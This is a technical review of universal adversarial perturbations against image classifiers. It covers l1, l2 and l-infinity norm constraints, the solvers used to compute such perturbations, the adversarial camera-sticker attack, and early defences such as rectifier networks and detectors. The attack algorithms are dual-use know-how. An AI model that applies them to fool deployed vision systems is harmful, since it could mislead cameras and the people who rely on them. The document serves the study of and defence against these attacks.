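# Defences against universal adversarial perturbations under l1, l2 and l-infinity constraints

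## Universal perturbations and the norm balls that bound them (2017)

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label such as "keyboard" or "street sign". Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberately chosen change to those values, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a network return the wrong label even though the image looks the same to a person. Attackers usually compute a separate perturbation for each image, called a per-input perturbation. A universal perturbation is a single vector, δ, that the attacker adds to every image, causing errors on a large share of them. A defence is any change to the classifier, its training or its input that keeps the labels correct when δ is present.

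The size of δ needs a limit, because an unlimited perturbation could replace the whole image. Researchers set this limit with a norm, which measures the length of a vector. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of δ's entries. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The norm ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose norm is at most ε, and the attacker may choose any of them.

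### What the 2017 experiments found

The subject begins with *Universal adversarial perturbations* by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, a preprint of October 2016 that appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2017. They took six networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and built one perturbation for each network from 10,000 training images. To do this, they pushed one image after another across the network's decision boundary, the surface in image space where two labels tie, and added up the pushes. They then added the resulting vector to 50,000 validation images not used to compute it and measured the fooling ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted label changed.

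"Universal adversarial perturbations" (2017) limits the perturbation to an l2 norm of 2,000 or an l-infinity norm of 10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Validation images have an average l2 norm of about 50,000 and an average l-infinity norm of about 250, so each limit is roughly 4% of the corresponding average norm. The perturbation is nearly invisible in most of the paper's examples.

| Network | Fooling ratio, l2 radius 2,000 | Fooling ratio, l-infinity radius 10 |
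|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The table has no l1 column because the experiments had none, although the paper's definition of a universal perturbation covers that norm too.

The attack also needed little data. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set. Perturbations also transferred between networks. The one for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five more than 53% of the time, while the one for GoogLeNet fooled them between 39% and 46% of the time. Each network has more than one such perturbation. Shuffling the training images produced five different ones for GoogLeNet, nearly perpendicular to one another (no pair had a normalised inner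 product above 0.1).

### Why one vector can fool so many images

On CaffeNet, a random vector of l2 norm 2,000 changed about 10% of the labels, while the universal perturbation of the same length changed 85%. This implies that the decision boundaries near different images have something in common. To find it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the boundaries' orientations. For each image they computed the shortest vector to the boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary where they meet. Most of these vectors lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. If their directions were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that fools an image, which on ImageNet means an l2 norm near 20,000. A random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace's 100 leading directions fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with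 about 10% for ordinary random noise and 85% for the universal perturbation.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) supplied the rest of the explanation a few months later, with two theorems about l2 length. Both measure length in units that put every image at distance 1 from its boundary. The first theorem treats the boundary near each image as flat. If the perpendiculars to these boundaries lie almost entirely in an m-dimensional subspace, then some vector with a length on the order of √m changes the label of most images when it is either added or subtracted. Random noise needs a length on the order of √d, where d is the number of pixel values, so a small m means a short perturbation. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is only L − 1. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the bound is too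 loose to explain the experimental results.

The second theorem covers curved decision boundaries. A perturbation parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but it can cross a boundary that curves towards the image. Suppose the boundary curves this way around almost every image, with curvature at least κ, along most directions in a shared m-dimensional subspace. Then, up to constants, a single vector of length 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ changes the label of most images, so stronger shared curvature allows a shorter universal perturbation.

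To check whether real networks meet this condition, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. They averaged the second-derivative matrices of the boundary near 100 training images and kept the directions of greatest average curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs, fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images. The 2017 algorithm needs at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar rate.

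This is good evidence for the curvature account, though the quantitative part rests on one small network, and neither theorem deals directly with l1 or l-infinity balls. The account also helps explain why universal perturbations vary, since a subspace holds many different vectors, and why they transfer between networks, since the curved subspaces of LeNet and a second network, NiN, overlap in their leading directions. It also suggests why retraining on perturbed images had helped so little in 2017, when the fooling ratio of VGG-F fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%. A network that learns to resist some directions in the subspace remains vulnerable to the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a robust classifier would have to suppress the shared curved directions, perhaps through an extra term in the training objective, and left that for later work.

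### Who would use a universal perturbation

A per-input attacker has to see the image and run an optimisation before the classifier receives it. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) notes that some attackers cannot do this, either because they lack the means to compute a perturbation on the spot or because they will choose the object to disguise only later, in the field. These attackers can use a universal perturbation prepared in advance. Such perturbations can also transfer between networks, which allows an attack on a network whose weights the attacker has never seen.

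Defenders usually plan for a better-informed attacker. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, can obtain the loss and its gradients for any input, and may change every pixel. The attacker also has sample images from the same source as the future inputs, and lacks only those inputs themselves.

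A camera with a sticker on its lens comes close to this situation. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed six small dots on transparent film with an office laser printer and fixed the film over the lens. Each dot appears in the image as a faint blurred patch that a viewer would probably take for dust. They filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug from many angles and distances, in five videos of 1,000 frames, each with a sticker designed to produce a specific wrong label. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, gave the correct label in about 27% of the frames and the attacker's chosen label in about 52%. In one keyboard video, it classified 548 frames as "mouse" and 271 as "keyboard". The number of frames given the chosen label matters more than the total number of errors, because harmless changes of angle or cropping also cause ImageNet classifiers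 to make mistakes, but not the same mistake repeatedly.

Still, the sticker matches the mathematical problem only imperfectly. Li and colleagues designed each sticker against a single class of object, so a sticker made for keyboards is universal over keyboards but not over everything the camera sees. No l_p norm bounds the dots. Each dot also blends its own colour with whatever lies behind it, so the change to a pixel depends partly on the scene, whereas δ is the same for every image. The case shows that attackers can perturb every frame without touching the object or knowing what the camera will see, but it does not show which norm or radius a defence should cover. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes similar later attacks that use coloured film in front of the lens and translucent stickers with raindrop patterns.

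### Three balls that do not nest

At the radii in common use, none of the three norm balls contains the others, so a defence against perturbations in one may not protect against those in the rest. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, which defenders usually scale to between 0 and 1. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) use radii of 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for l-infinity.

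The l1 ball permits a few large changes. A budget of 12 allows 12 of the 3,072 values to move from one end of their range to the other, or all of them to move by about 1/255. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) supports this reading. It finds that, among convex l_p balls, the l1 ball fits most tightly around the set of perturbations that alter only a fixed number of entries. The l-infinity ball instead allows a small change to every value, and leaving one pixel unchanged does not allow larger changes elsewhere. An l2 budget of 0.5 allows one value to move by 0.5 or all of them to move by about 0.009. The l2 norm penalises concentrated changes more than l1 does because it squares each entry.

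A vector from each ball shows how far apart they are.

| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | l1 norm (limit 12) | l2 norm (limit 0.5) | l-infinity norm (limit 0.031) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Twelve values move by 1 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| One value moves by 0.3, the rest by about 0.0072 | 22.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each row meets one limit exactly and exceeds the other two. The first is a corner of the l-infinity ball and has more than three times the permitted l2 norm and eight times the permitted l1 norm. The third is slightly harder to construct because most simple l2 perturbations fall into one of the other balls. By Croce and Hein's formula, every perturbation with an l2 norm below about 0.22 lies in the l1 ball or the l-infinity ball, but some with l2 norms between 0.22 and 0.5 lie in neither.

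*Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives the general condition under which neither of two norm balls contains the other. For norms p < q in d dimensions, ε_p must be larger than ε_q but smaller than ε_q multiplied by d^(1/p − 1/q). For l1 and l-infinity on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the upper limit is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4, so an l1 radius of 12 is well within the range.

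Real attacks do go near the corners of these balls. When Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks, none of the perturbations from the l1 attack lay in the l-infinity ball, and none from the l-infinity attack lay in the l1 ball. In the later paper, a CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein trained against l-infinity perturbations kept 48.1% accuracy under l-infinity attack but only 7.7% under l1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, add that a defence against one type of perturbation can sometimes make a model more vulnerable to another. All of these measurements concern per-input attacks. The geometry of the balls is the same for universal attacks, but the accuracy figures may differ, so l-infinity results alone don't establish whether a universal defence works against l1 perturbations.

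### Three risks and their order

The gap between universal and per-input attacks has an exact form. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss on image x with true label y, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and let E stand for the average over the data. Mummadi and colleagues define three risks, which in plain notation are:

- expected risk = E[ L(x, y) ]
- universal risk = max over δ in the ball of E[ L(x + δ, y) ]
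- per-input risk = E[ max over δ in the ball of L(x + δ, y) ]

Universal risk and per-input risk differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. For universal risk, the attacker chooses one δ before seeing the images it will be applied to, while for per-input risk the attacker chooses a δ for each image after seeing it.

Expected risk is never larger than universal risk, and universal risk is never larger than per-input risk. The first inequality holds because the ball contains the zero vector, so a universal attacker can always leave the images unchanged, which gives the expected risk. The second holds because a per-input attacker can apply the worst universal perturbation to every image, which gives the universal risk, and can raise the risk further by switching to another vector on any image where that vector does more damage.

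The universal risk can be much lower than the per-input risk. Suppose there are two images and a norm ball in which one vector fools the classifier only on the first image, another fools it only on the second, and no vector fools it on both. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the universal risk is 0.5, because the same vector must be used for both images. A per-input attacker can use a different vector for each image and fool the classifier on both, so the per-input risk is 1.

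It follows that a classifier with low per-input risk over a ball has low universal risk over the same ball. Per-input robustness is therefore sufficient, but it is more than a defence against universal attacks needs. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the excess is protection against the erasure of image features. In their illustrations for scene segmentation, per-input perturbations both add patterns of the wrong scene and weaken real features, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because an attacker who does not know where an edge is cannot erase it.

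Shafahi and colleagues report that universal attacks on ImageNet generally use an l-infinity radius of 10 on the 0–255 scale, whereas per-input perturbations of radius 2 often do considerable damage, and that per-input defences concentrate on the smaller radii. A per-input guarantee at radius 2 does not extend to universal perturbations of radius 10.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

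Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights w to lower the expected risk. Adversarial training lowers one of the other two, nearly always the per-input risk. For N training images the problem is

min over w of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ in the ball of L(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

and it runs as a loop. For each batch of images, an inner attack looks for the perturbations that most raise the current network's loss, and an outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The usual inner attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeatedly takes the step of fixed length that raises the loss fastest and, whenever the perturbation has left the ball, replaces it with the nearest point inside. Every PGD step needs its own pass through the network and back, which is where most of the expense comes from. The universal version of the problem has a single δ and moves the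 maximum outside the sum:

min over w of max over δ in the ball of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

In the 2022 conference version of their paper, Croce and Hein call the per-input form the only general method that still ensures robustness across architectures and datasets. Many rival defences had failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Because per-input risk is an upper bound on universal risk, the method should also work against universal perturbations, provided the inner attack comes close to the true maximum.

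Per-input PGD training protects networks against universal perturbations but lowers their clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity radius of 8 out of 255, Shafahi and colleagues found that a normally trained network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, but only 9.2% with a universal perturbation added. After per-input PGD training, the figures were 87.25% and 86.1%. Networks that they trained directly against universal perturbations lost at most about two points of clean accuracy, compared with about eight for PGD training, which suggests that much of the PGD loss came from protecting against per-input attacks.

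### Fooling ratio and universal accuracy

Those last figures are universal accuracies, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest universal perturbation found. The fooling ratio instead measures the share of images whose predicted label changes, regardless of the true label. An image that the classifier originally mislabelled therefore counts as fooled if its predicted label changes, even to the correct one.

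Universal accuracy cannot be calculated from the fooling ratio and clean accuracy alone. Suppose a network has 70% clean accuracy and a universal perturbation changes 40% of its predicted labels. If every change spoils a correct prediction, universal accuracy is 30%. If the perturbation changes 40% of the correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, and none of the new labels is correct, universal accuracy is 42%. A defence can also improve its fooling ratio while losing clean accuracy, because a network that returns the same wrong label with and without δ does not count as fooled. Reporting universal accuracy alongside clean accuracy shows this loss.

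The fooling ratio and universal accuracy are both measured on the worst vector that a particular attack found, which may not be the worst in the ball, because nobody can search the whole ball. A weak attack gives a fooling ratio that is too low and a universal accuracy that is too high, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak.

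## Computing one perturbation for many inputs under each norm (2017 to 2018)

Training a classifier against universal perturbations requires a damaging δ. A δ that fools the network may do little harm once training has changed the weights, so the search for δ has to be repeated throughout training, and its speed matters about as much as the strength of the δ it finds. The methods from 2017 and 2018 build δ from perturbations computed for single images, from gradient steps on the average loss, or from a linear approximation of the network.

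### Adding up pushes from DeepFool

The 2017 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with δ = 0 and goes through the training images one at a time. For each image x it does the following:

1. Compare the network's label for x + δ with its label for x. If they differ, δ already fools the network on this image, so move on to the next one.
2. Otherwise, find the vector r of smallest l2 length for which the label of x + δ + r differs from the label of x.
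3. Replace δ by δ + r. If the new δ lies outside the norm ball, replace it by the nearest point inside.

After each pass over the images, the algorithm measures the fooling ratio on them and stops once the ratio reaches a preset target. It needs no true labels, because it only compares the network's predictions with one another.

Step 2 uses DeepFool, an attack on single images that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived from the geometry of linear classifiers. A linear classifier with two classes computes a score f(x) = a·x + b and chooses the label by its sign. The boundary between the classes is flat, its distance from x is |f(x)| / ‖a‖₂, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is −f(x)a / ‖a‖₂².

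A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point and makes the push that would reach the approximate boundary. It repeats this from each new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, each rival label has its own boundary. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one by dividing the score gap between the current label and the rival by the l2 norm of that gap's gradient, and then pushes towards the nearest. The pushes often end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens their sum by 2% to cross it.

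The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest possible total push, but in practice the pushes are very short. On GoogLeNet they averaged 0.19% of the image's l2 norm, and each took about 0.8 seconds to compute on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, a pass over 10,000 images could take more than two hours, although the universal algorithm saves time by skipping images that δ already fools.

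The outer loop is not guaranteed to converge either, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. A push that moves one image across its boundary can move an earlier image back, and the projection in step 3 can then undo part of the push. If no vector in the ball reaches the target fooling ratio, the loop never ends unless the user limits the number of passes.

Another problem is that step 2 minimises l2 length even when δ is constrained under a different norm. An l-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel value by the full ε, but the shortest l2 step changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so most values change very little. DeepFool has variants for other norms, including an l-infinity one that changes every value by the same amount, but the 2017 universal algorithm doesn't use them.

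### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Shafahi and colleagues instead maximise a single quantity, the average loss over the training images. This is the inner half of the universal min-max problem, with the weights held fixed. For each small batch of images, they compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to δ, take a step that raises this loss, and project δ back onto the ball. Since every image receives the same δ, the gradient is the average of the gradients for the individual images. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute it for the whole batch, and graphics cards process a batch far more efficiently than one image at a time.

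The average loss is a flawed target because a perturbation can raise it enormously by making the network extremely confident and wrong about a single image. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose a batch holds ten images from a dataset with ten classes. One perturbation produces a loss of 100 on the first image and 0.1 on each of the others, for an average of 10.09, and the network still labels those other nine correctly. A second perturbation produces a loss of 3 on every image, so the network gives each true label a probability of about 5%. The highest of the ten class probabilities is always at least 10%, so the network gets all ten images wrong. An attacker who maximises plain cross-entropy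 would still choose the first perturbation, because its average loss is higher.

Shafahi and colleagues fix this by capping each image's loss at a constant β. With β = 9, the first perturbation scores 0.99 and the second still scores 3. Once an image's loss exceeds β, small changes to δ no longer affect its capped loss, so only the remaining images contribute to the average gradient and determine the step. In runs on five random subsets of the training data, attacks on Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, lowered accuracy further with β = 9 than without a cap.

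Stochastic gradient methods are guaranteed to converge when the step size shrinks over time, and Shafahi and colleagues count this as an advantage over the DeepFool-based solver. The advantage is limited because, for a function as irregular as a network's loss, convergence normally means reaching a point where no small change makes the perturbation more effective, and a much more effective one may exist elsewhere in the ball. Their experiments also used a step size of 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and they did not mention shrinking it.

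### The steepest step under each norm

The best direction for a step depends on the norm that measures its length. Let g be the average gradient and v a small step. To first order, the average loss rises by g·v. The steepest-ascent step is the v that maximizes g·v among steps with l_p norm at most α. Tramèr and Boneh give the solution for each norm, as does *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019). Both papers deal with per-input attacks, but the same derivation applies to a universal attack when g is the average gradient.

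- Under l-infinity, every entry may move by up to α regardless of the others. Each should move by the full α in the direction of its own gradient, so v = α·sign(g), and the gain is α times the sum of the |gᵢ|.
- Under l2, the inner product of g with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two point the same way. The step is v = αg / ‖g‖₂, and the gain is α‖g‖₂.
- Under l1, all entries share one budget, and a unit of it buys a gain of |gᵢ| at entry i. The whole budget should go to the entry with the largest |gᵢ|, moved in the direction of its gradient, and the gain is α times that largest value.

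PGD repeats these steps, though many papers use the name only for its l-infinity form, the sign step followed by clipping.

The exact l1 step is slow because it changes one entry at a time, so 50 steps on a CIFAR-10 image can alter at most 50 of its 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh therefore move every entry whose gradient is above a chosen percentile, by equal amounts that add up to the step length. Maini and colleagues draw a random number k between 5 and 20 at each step and move the k entries with the largest gradients by α/k each. They found that the randomness also reduced gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the network's gradients are of little use for finding them.

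Both l1 attacks also skip entries that are already at the end of the pixel range, where a further move would have no effect. This works less well for a universal attack, because the same entry may be fully white in one image and dark in another, and skipping it would lose the gain on the darker image.

### Projecting back onto the ball

Projection always picks the nearest point by Euclidean distance, whatever norm defines the ball.

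Projection onto the l-infinity ball clips each entry to the range [−ε, ε]. For l2, projection multiplies the whole vector δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction. Projection onto the l1 ball is more complicated. The algorithm sorts the absolute values of the entries and finds the threshold η that will make the new absolute values add up to exactly ε. It then subtracts η from each absolute value, sets negative results to zero, and keeps the original signs. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), which builds attacks from the same three steepest-ascent steps, also treats l1 as the complicated case for projection.

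The vector (0.15, 0.08, −0.02) lies outside all three balls of radius 0.1. Its projections are:

| Ball of radius 0.1 | Nearest point to (0.15, 0.08, −0.02) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.1, 0.08, −0.02) | Only the entry over the limit |
| l2 | (0.088, 0.047, −0.012) | Every entry shrinks by the same factor |
| l1 | (0.085, 0.015, 0) | Every entry moves 0.065 towards zero or stops there |

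The l1 projection sets small entries of δ to zero, so it tends to concentrate δ on a few entries even after steps that changed many.

### A worked example with two images

If two images have only two pixel values each, and the gradients of the loss are (3, 1) on the first and (1, −2) on the second, the average gradient is g = (2, −0.5). The table gives the best single step of length ε = 0.1 from δ = 0 under each norm, and the resulting first-order rise in loss.

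| Norm | Universal step | Rise on image 1 | Rise on image 2 | Average rise | Average rise with a separate step for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| l2 | (0.097, −0.024) | 0.267 | 0.146 | 0.206 | 0.270 |
| l1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The universal attacker gains less than a per-input attacker because raising the second value would increase the loss on the first image and lower it on the second. A per-input attacker raises the value for the first image and lowers it for the second. Under l-infinity, for example, the separate steps (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) increase the loss by 0.4 on the first image and 0.3 on the second.

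The attacker also has to average the gradients before taking the sign. The signs of the two gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average to (1, 0). A step based on that average would be (0.1, 0) and would gain 0.2 instead of 0.25. Averaging the signs ignores the gradients' sizes, which show that the second image is more sensitive to changes in the second value.

For any gradients and any of the three norms, the universal gain is at most the per-input gain, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms (the triangle inequality). This is the first-order version of the fact that universal risk is at most per-input risk. How much the universal attacker loses depends on the gradients. In this example, the universal step keeps 71% of the per-input gain under l-infinity and 80% under l1. If the gradients were (3, 1) and (1, 3), the l-infinity attacker would lose nothing,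 because the signs agree, while the l1 attacker would lose a third, because the largest entry is in a different position in each gradient.

These gains hold only while the loss is close to linear. Real losses curve within the ball, so attackers take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Singular vectors of a linearised network

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use neither labels nor a loss function. They choose a hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the network that turns the image into a long list of numbers, and look for the δ that changes those numbers most. For a small δ, the layer's output on image x changes by about J(x)δ, where the Jacobian matrix J(x) holds the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel value.

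To make the perturbation universal, Khrulkov and Oseledets stack one layer's Jacobians for a batch of images into a matrix A. They maximise ‖Aδ‖_q over all δ with an l_p norm of ε. The value of p sets the norm that limits the perturbation, and q determines how the changes in the layer's output are combined across images. The solution is the (p, q)-singular vector of A, scaled to length ε. They reason that a large disturbance in one layer should grow through the later layers and change the label.

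This linearised problem is harder than maximising the linearised loss, where every norm has a simple formula for the best step. Because ‖Aδ‖_q is convex in δ, it reaches its maximum over a norm ball at one of the ball's extreme points, and the number of these points determines how hard the search is.

The extreme points of the l1 ball put the whole budget on a single coordinate. Since δ and −δ give the same value of ‖Aδ‖_q, there are only 3,072 candidates for a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker finds the exact solution by computing the q-norm of each column of A and picking the coordinate whose column has the largest. When p and q are both 2, the solution is the top singular vector of A. The power method finds it by multiplying a starting vector by A and then by the transpose of A, rescaling, and repeating.

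The l-infinity ball has one corner for every pattern of plus and minus signs, so it has 2^3072 corners for a CIFAR-10 image. With q = 2, choosing the best signs includes max-cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Max-cut has no known efficient exact algorithm, so none is known for the general case either.

An exception is q = ∞, where the best δ copies the signs of the row of A with the largest sum of absolute values. But each row describes one output for one image, so this exact solution maximises the change in only that output. Uncapped cross-entropy can similarly favour an error on one image. Finding the solution also requires every entry of A. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that the matrix would need about 30 terabytes.

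They instead use a generalised power method from 1974, which works for any p and q. It needs only the products of A and its transpose with a vector, which standard deep-learning software can compute without storing the matrix. For an l-infinity limit and q = 2, each round replaces δ with ε·sign(AᵀAδ).

The two-image example shows how this method can miss the best corner. If we treat each image's loss as its only output, the rows of A are (3, 1) and (1, −2). Starting from (0.1, −0.1), the method computes AᵀAδ = (0.9, −0.4). This has the same signs as the starting point, so the method stops there with ‖Aδ‖₂ = 0.361. The corner (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.412, but the method finds it only from a different starting point.

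The example also shows a drawback of ignoring the loss: a norm gives equal weight to changes in the harmful and harmless directions. The corner (0.1, 0.1) causes the larger change in output, but it raises the loss on the first image by 0.4 and lowers it on the second by 0.1. The average rise is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the sign step.

In measurements on real networks, too, a larger disturbance did not always cause more errors. On VGG-19, a perturbation computed from a layer with a singular value of about 785 fooled the network on 60% of images, while one computed from a later layer with a value of about 3,064 fooled it on 52%.

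Khrulkov and Oseledets's method works well with very little data. With 64 images and an l-infinity radius of 10, it fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With only 16 images, it fooled VGG-19 on 56%. These runs used q = 10. A value near 5 did slightly better, at about 63%.

They estimate that a perturbation with a fooling ratio of about 60% takes one minute to compute from 32 images, excluding the one-off set-up of the matrix products. On the same hardware, the DeepFool-based solver took ten minutes with 128 images and reached about 20%. The DeepFool-based solver does better when data are plentiful. It had reached 77.8% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images, whereas the singular-vector method levels off at around 63% on that network.

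The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, compared with 52% for the perturbation computed for VGG-16 itself. Both perturbations have the same l-infinity norm, so the search on VGG-16 had missed a stronger one of that size. Khrulkov and Oseledets also proposed penalising the size of the Jacobians during training as a defence, but left testing it for later. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) returned to the method to look for perturbations that change few pixels.

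### How fast and how strong the solvers are

Shafahi and colleagues compared their gradient solver with the DeepFool-based one by running each for ten passes over the same 5,000 training images. Both used an l-infinity radius of 10 for ImageNet, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 76.5 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy on validation images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

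| Network and dataset | No perturbation | DeepFool-based solver | Gradient solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, ImageNet | 69.7% | 40.7% (9,856 s) | 19.8% (482 s) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 70.9% | 36.0% (6,076 s) | 22.5% (953 s) |
| WideResNet 32-10, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 20.0% | 13.9% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.3% | 24.9% | 5.7% |

The gradient solver was about 20 times as fast as the DeepFool-based solver on InceptionV1 and 6 times as fast on VGG-16. On InceptionV1 it took about 0.01 seconds per image visited, while the other took about 0.2.

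The accuracy gap is harder to interpret because it reflects a fixed budget of data and time. In 2017, the DeepFool-based solver reached a fooling ratio of 78.9% on GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, with 10,000 training images. That implies a universal accuracy of about 21% or less, unless the perturbation corrected many of the network's original mistakes. The two experiments used different copies of the network, but the older solver can apparently find strong perturbations when it has more data and time. The fixed-budget result is more useful to a defender who has to run the search repeatedly.

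The update rule made an even larger difference than the solver. Shafahi and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the CIFAR-10 network with four update rules, using 5,000 training images, batches of 128 and a step size or learning rate of 1. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves δ by the learning rate times the gradient, left the network with 42.56% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 13.79% with sign-based PGD, 13.30% with Adam, which rescales each entry by its recent gradient sizes, and 13.08% with SGD with momentum, which accumulates past gradients.

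Small steps are a likely reason for plain SGD's weak result. Maini and colleagues note that raw gradients near the original image are usually too small for efficient progress. A sign step moves every entry by the full step size, however small the gradient is. Momentum without normalisation worked just as well, but Shafahi and colleagues found that Adam and PGD converged faster and depended less on the learning rate. Plain SGD produced a noisy pattern, while the perturbations from Adam and PGD had clear geometric shapes and checkerboards.

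All four runs used the same weights, so an evaluator who used only plain SGD would have reported an accuracy three times as high as the undefended network had under the other attacks. Researchers have since built stronger attacks.

The measured comparisons also cover a narrow range of norms. Shafahi and colleagues say l2 attacks lead to similar conclusions, but their accuracy figures are for l-infinity, as are the fooling ratios of Khrulkov and Oseledets. For l1, the steps and projections come from work on per-input attacks, and none of these experiments measured how well a universal l1 attack works.

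Even the faster solver is too slow to run from scratch before every weight update. At 482 seconds per perturbation, 1,000 updates would take more than five days, and training on ImageNet takes far more updates than that. Early training defences therefore reused stored perturbations or computed faster approximations. Universal adversarial training later avoided restarting by keeping one δ and improving it by a single step at each update.

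## Rectifiers, feature repair and detectors added to a trained classifier (2017 to 2021)

A perturbation that fools a classifier will keep fooling it if the classifier's weights never change, so a defender can compute a few dozen perturbations once, even if this is slow, and train a separate component to counter them. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups left the trained classifier unchanged and added a network that cleans the image, small units that repair the classifier's internal signals, or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. This suits an operator who cannot retrain a deployed model. The weakness is that an attacker can compute new perturbations against the classifier and the added component together, and most of the published results come from attacks that did not target both.

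### A rectifier in front of the classifier

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) introduced the first defence designed specifically for universal perturbations, the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN). The PRN takes a 224-by-224 colour image and returns another of the same size, which can go to the classifier in place of the original. It consists of convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights called filters across the image.

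To train the PRN, Akhtar and colleagues attach it to the classifier's input and freeze the classifier's weights. Some training images are clean and others carry a universal perturbation. The loss compares the combined network's prediction with the label that the classifier alone gives to the clean version of the image. The PRN therefore only has to produce an image that the classifier labels the same way as the clean one, without recovering the clean image pixel by pixel. It isn't trained to correct the classifier's mistakes on clean images.

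For each network, the 2017 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues supplied 25 perturbations with an l-infinity norm of 10 and 25 with an l2 norm of 2,000. All had fooling ratios of at least 80%. Akhtar and colleagues used 20 of each kind for training and kept five for testing. More patterns should give a better PRN, but computing hundreds would have taken too long, so they made synthetic ones with a random walk. The l-infinity version works as follows:

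1. Start from the zero vector.
2. Pick a real perturbation at random, rescale it to l2 length 1, and add it to the vector after multiplying it by a random number between 0 and 10.
3. Repeat step 2 until the largest entry reaches the l-infinity limit.
4. Keep the result if its l2 norm is at least the average l2 norm of the real perturbations.

The walk stays in the subspace spanned by the real perturbations, where one would expect to find more of them based on the theory of shared curved directions. The synthetic vectors generally fool the classifier less often than the real ones, but adding them brought each training set up to 250 perturbations and improved the PRN.

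Rectifying an unperturbed image can lower accuracy by 1% to 2%, so a separate detector determines whether the classifier receives the PRN's output or the original image. The detector takes the difference between the PRN's input and output, converts it to greyscale, and computes its discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. A support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, then uses the transform to label the image as clean or perturbed.

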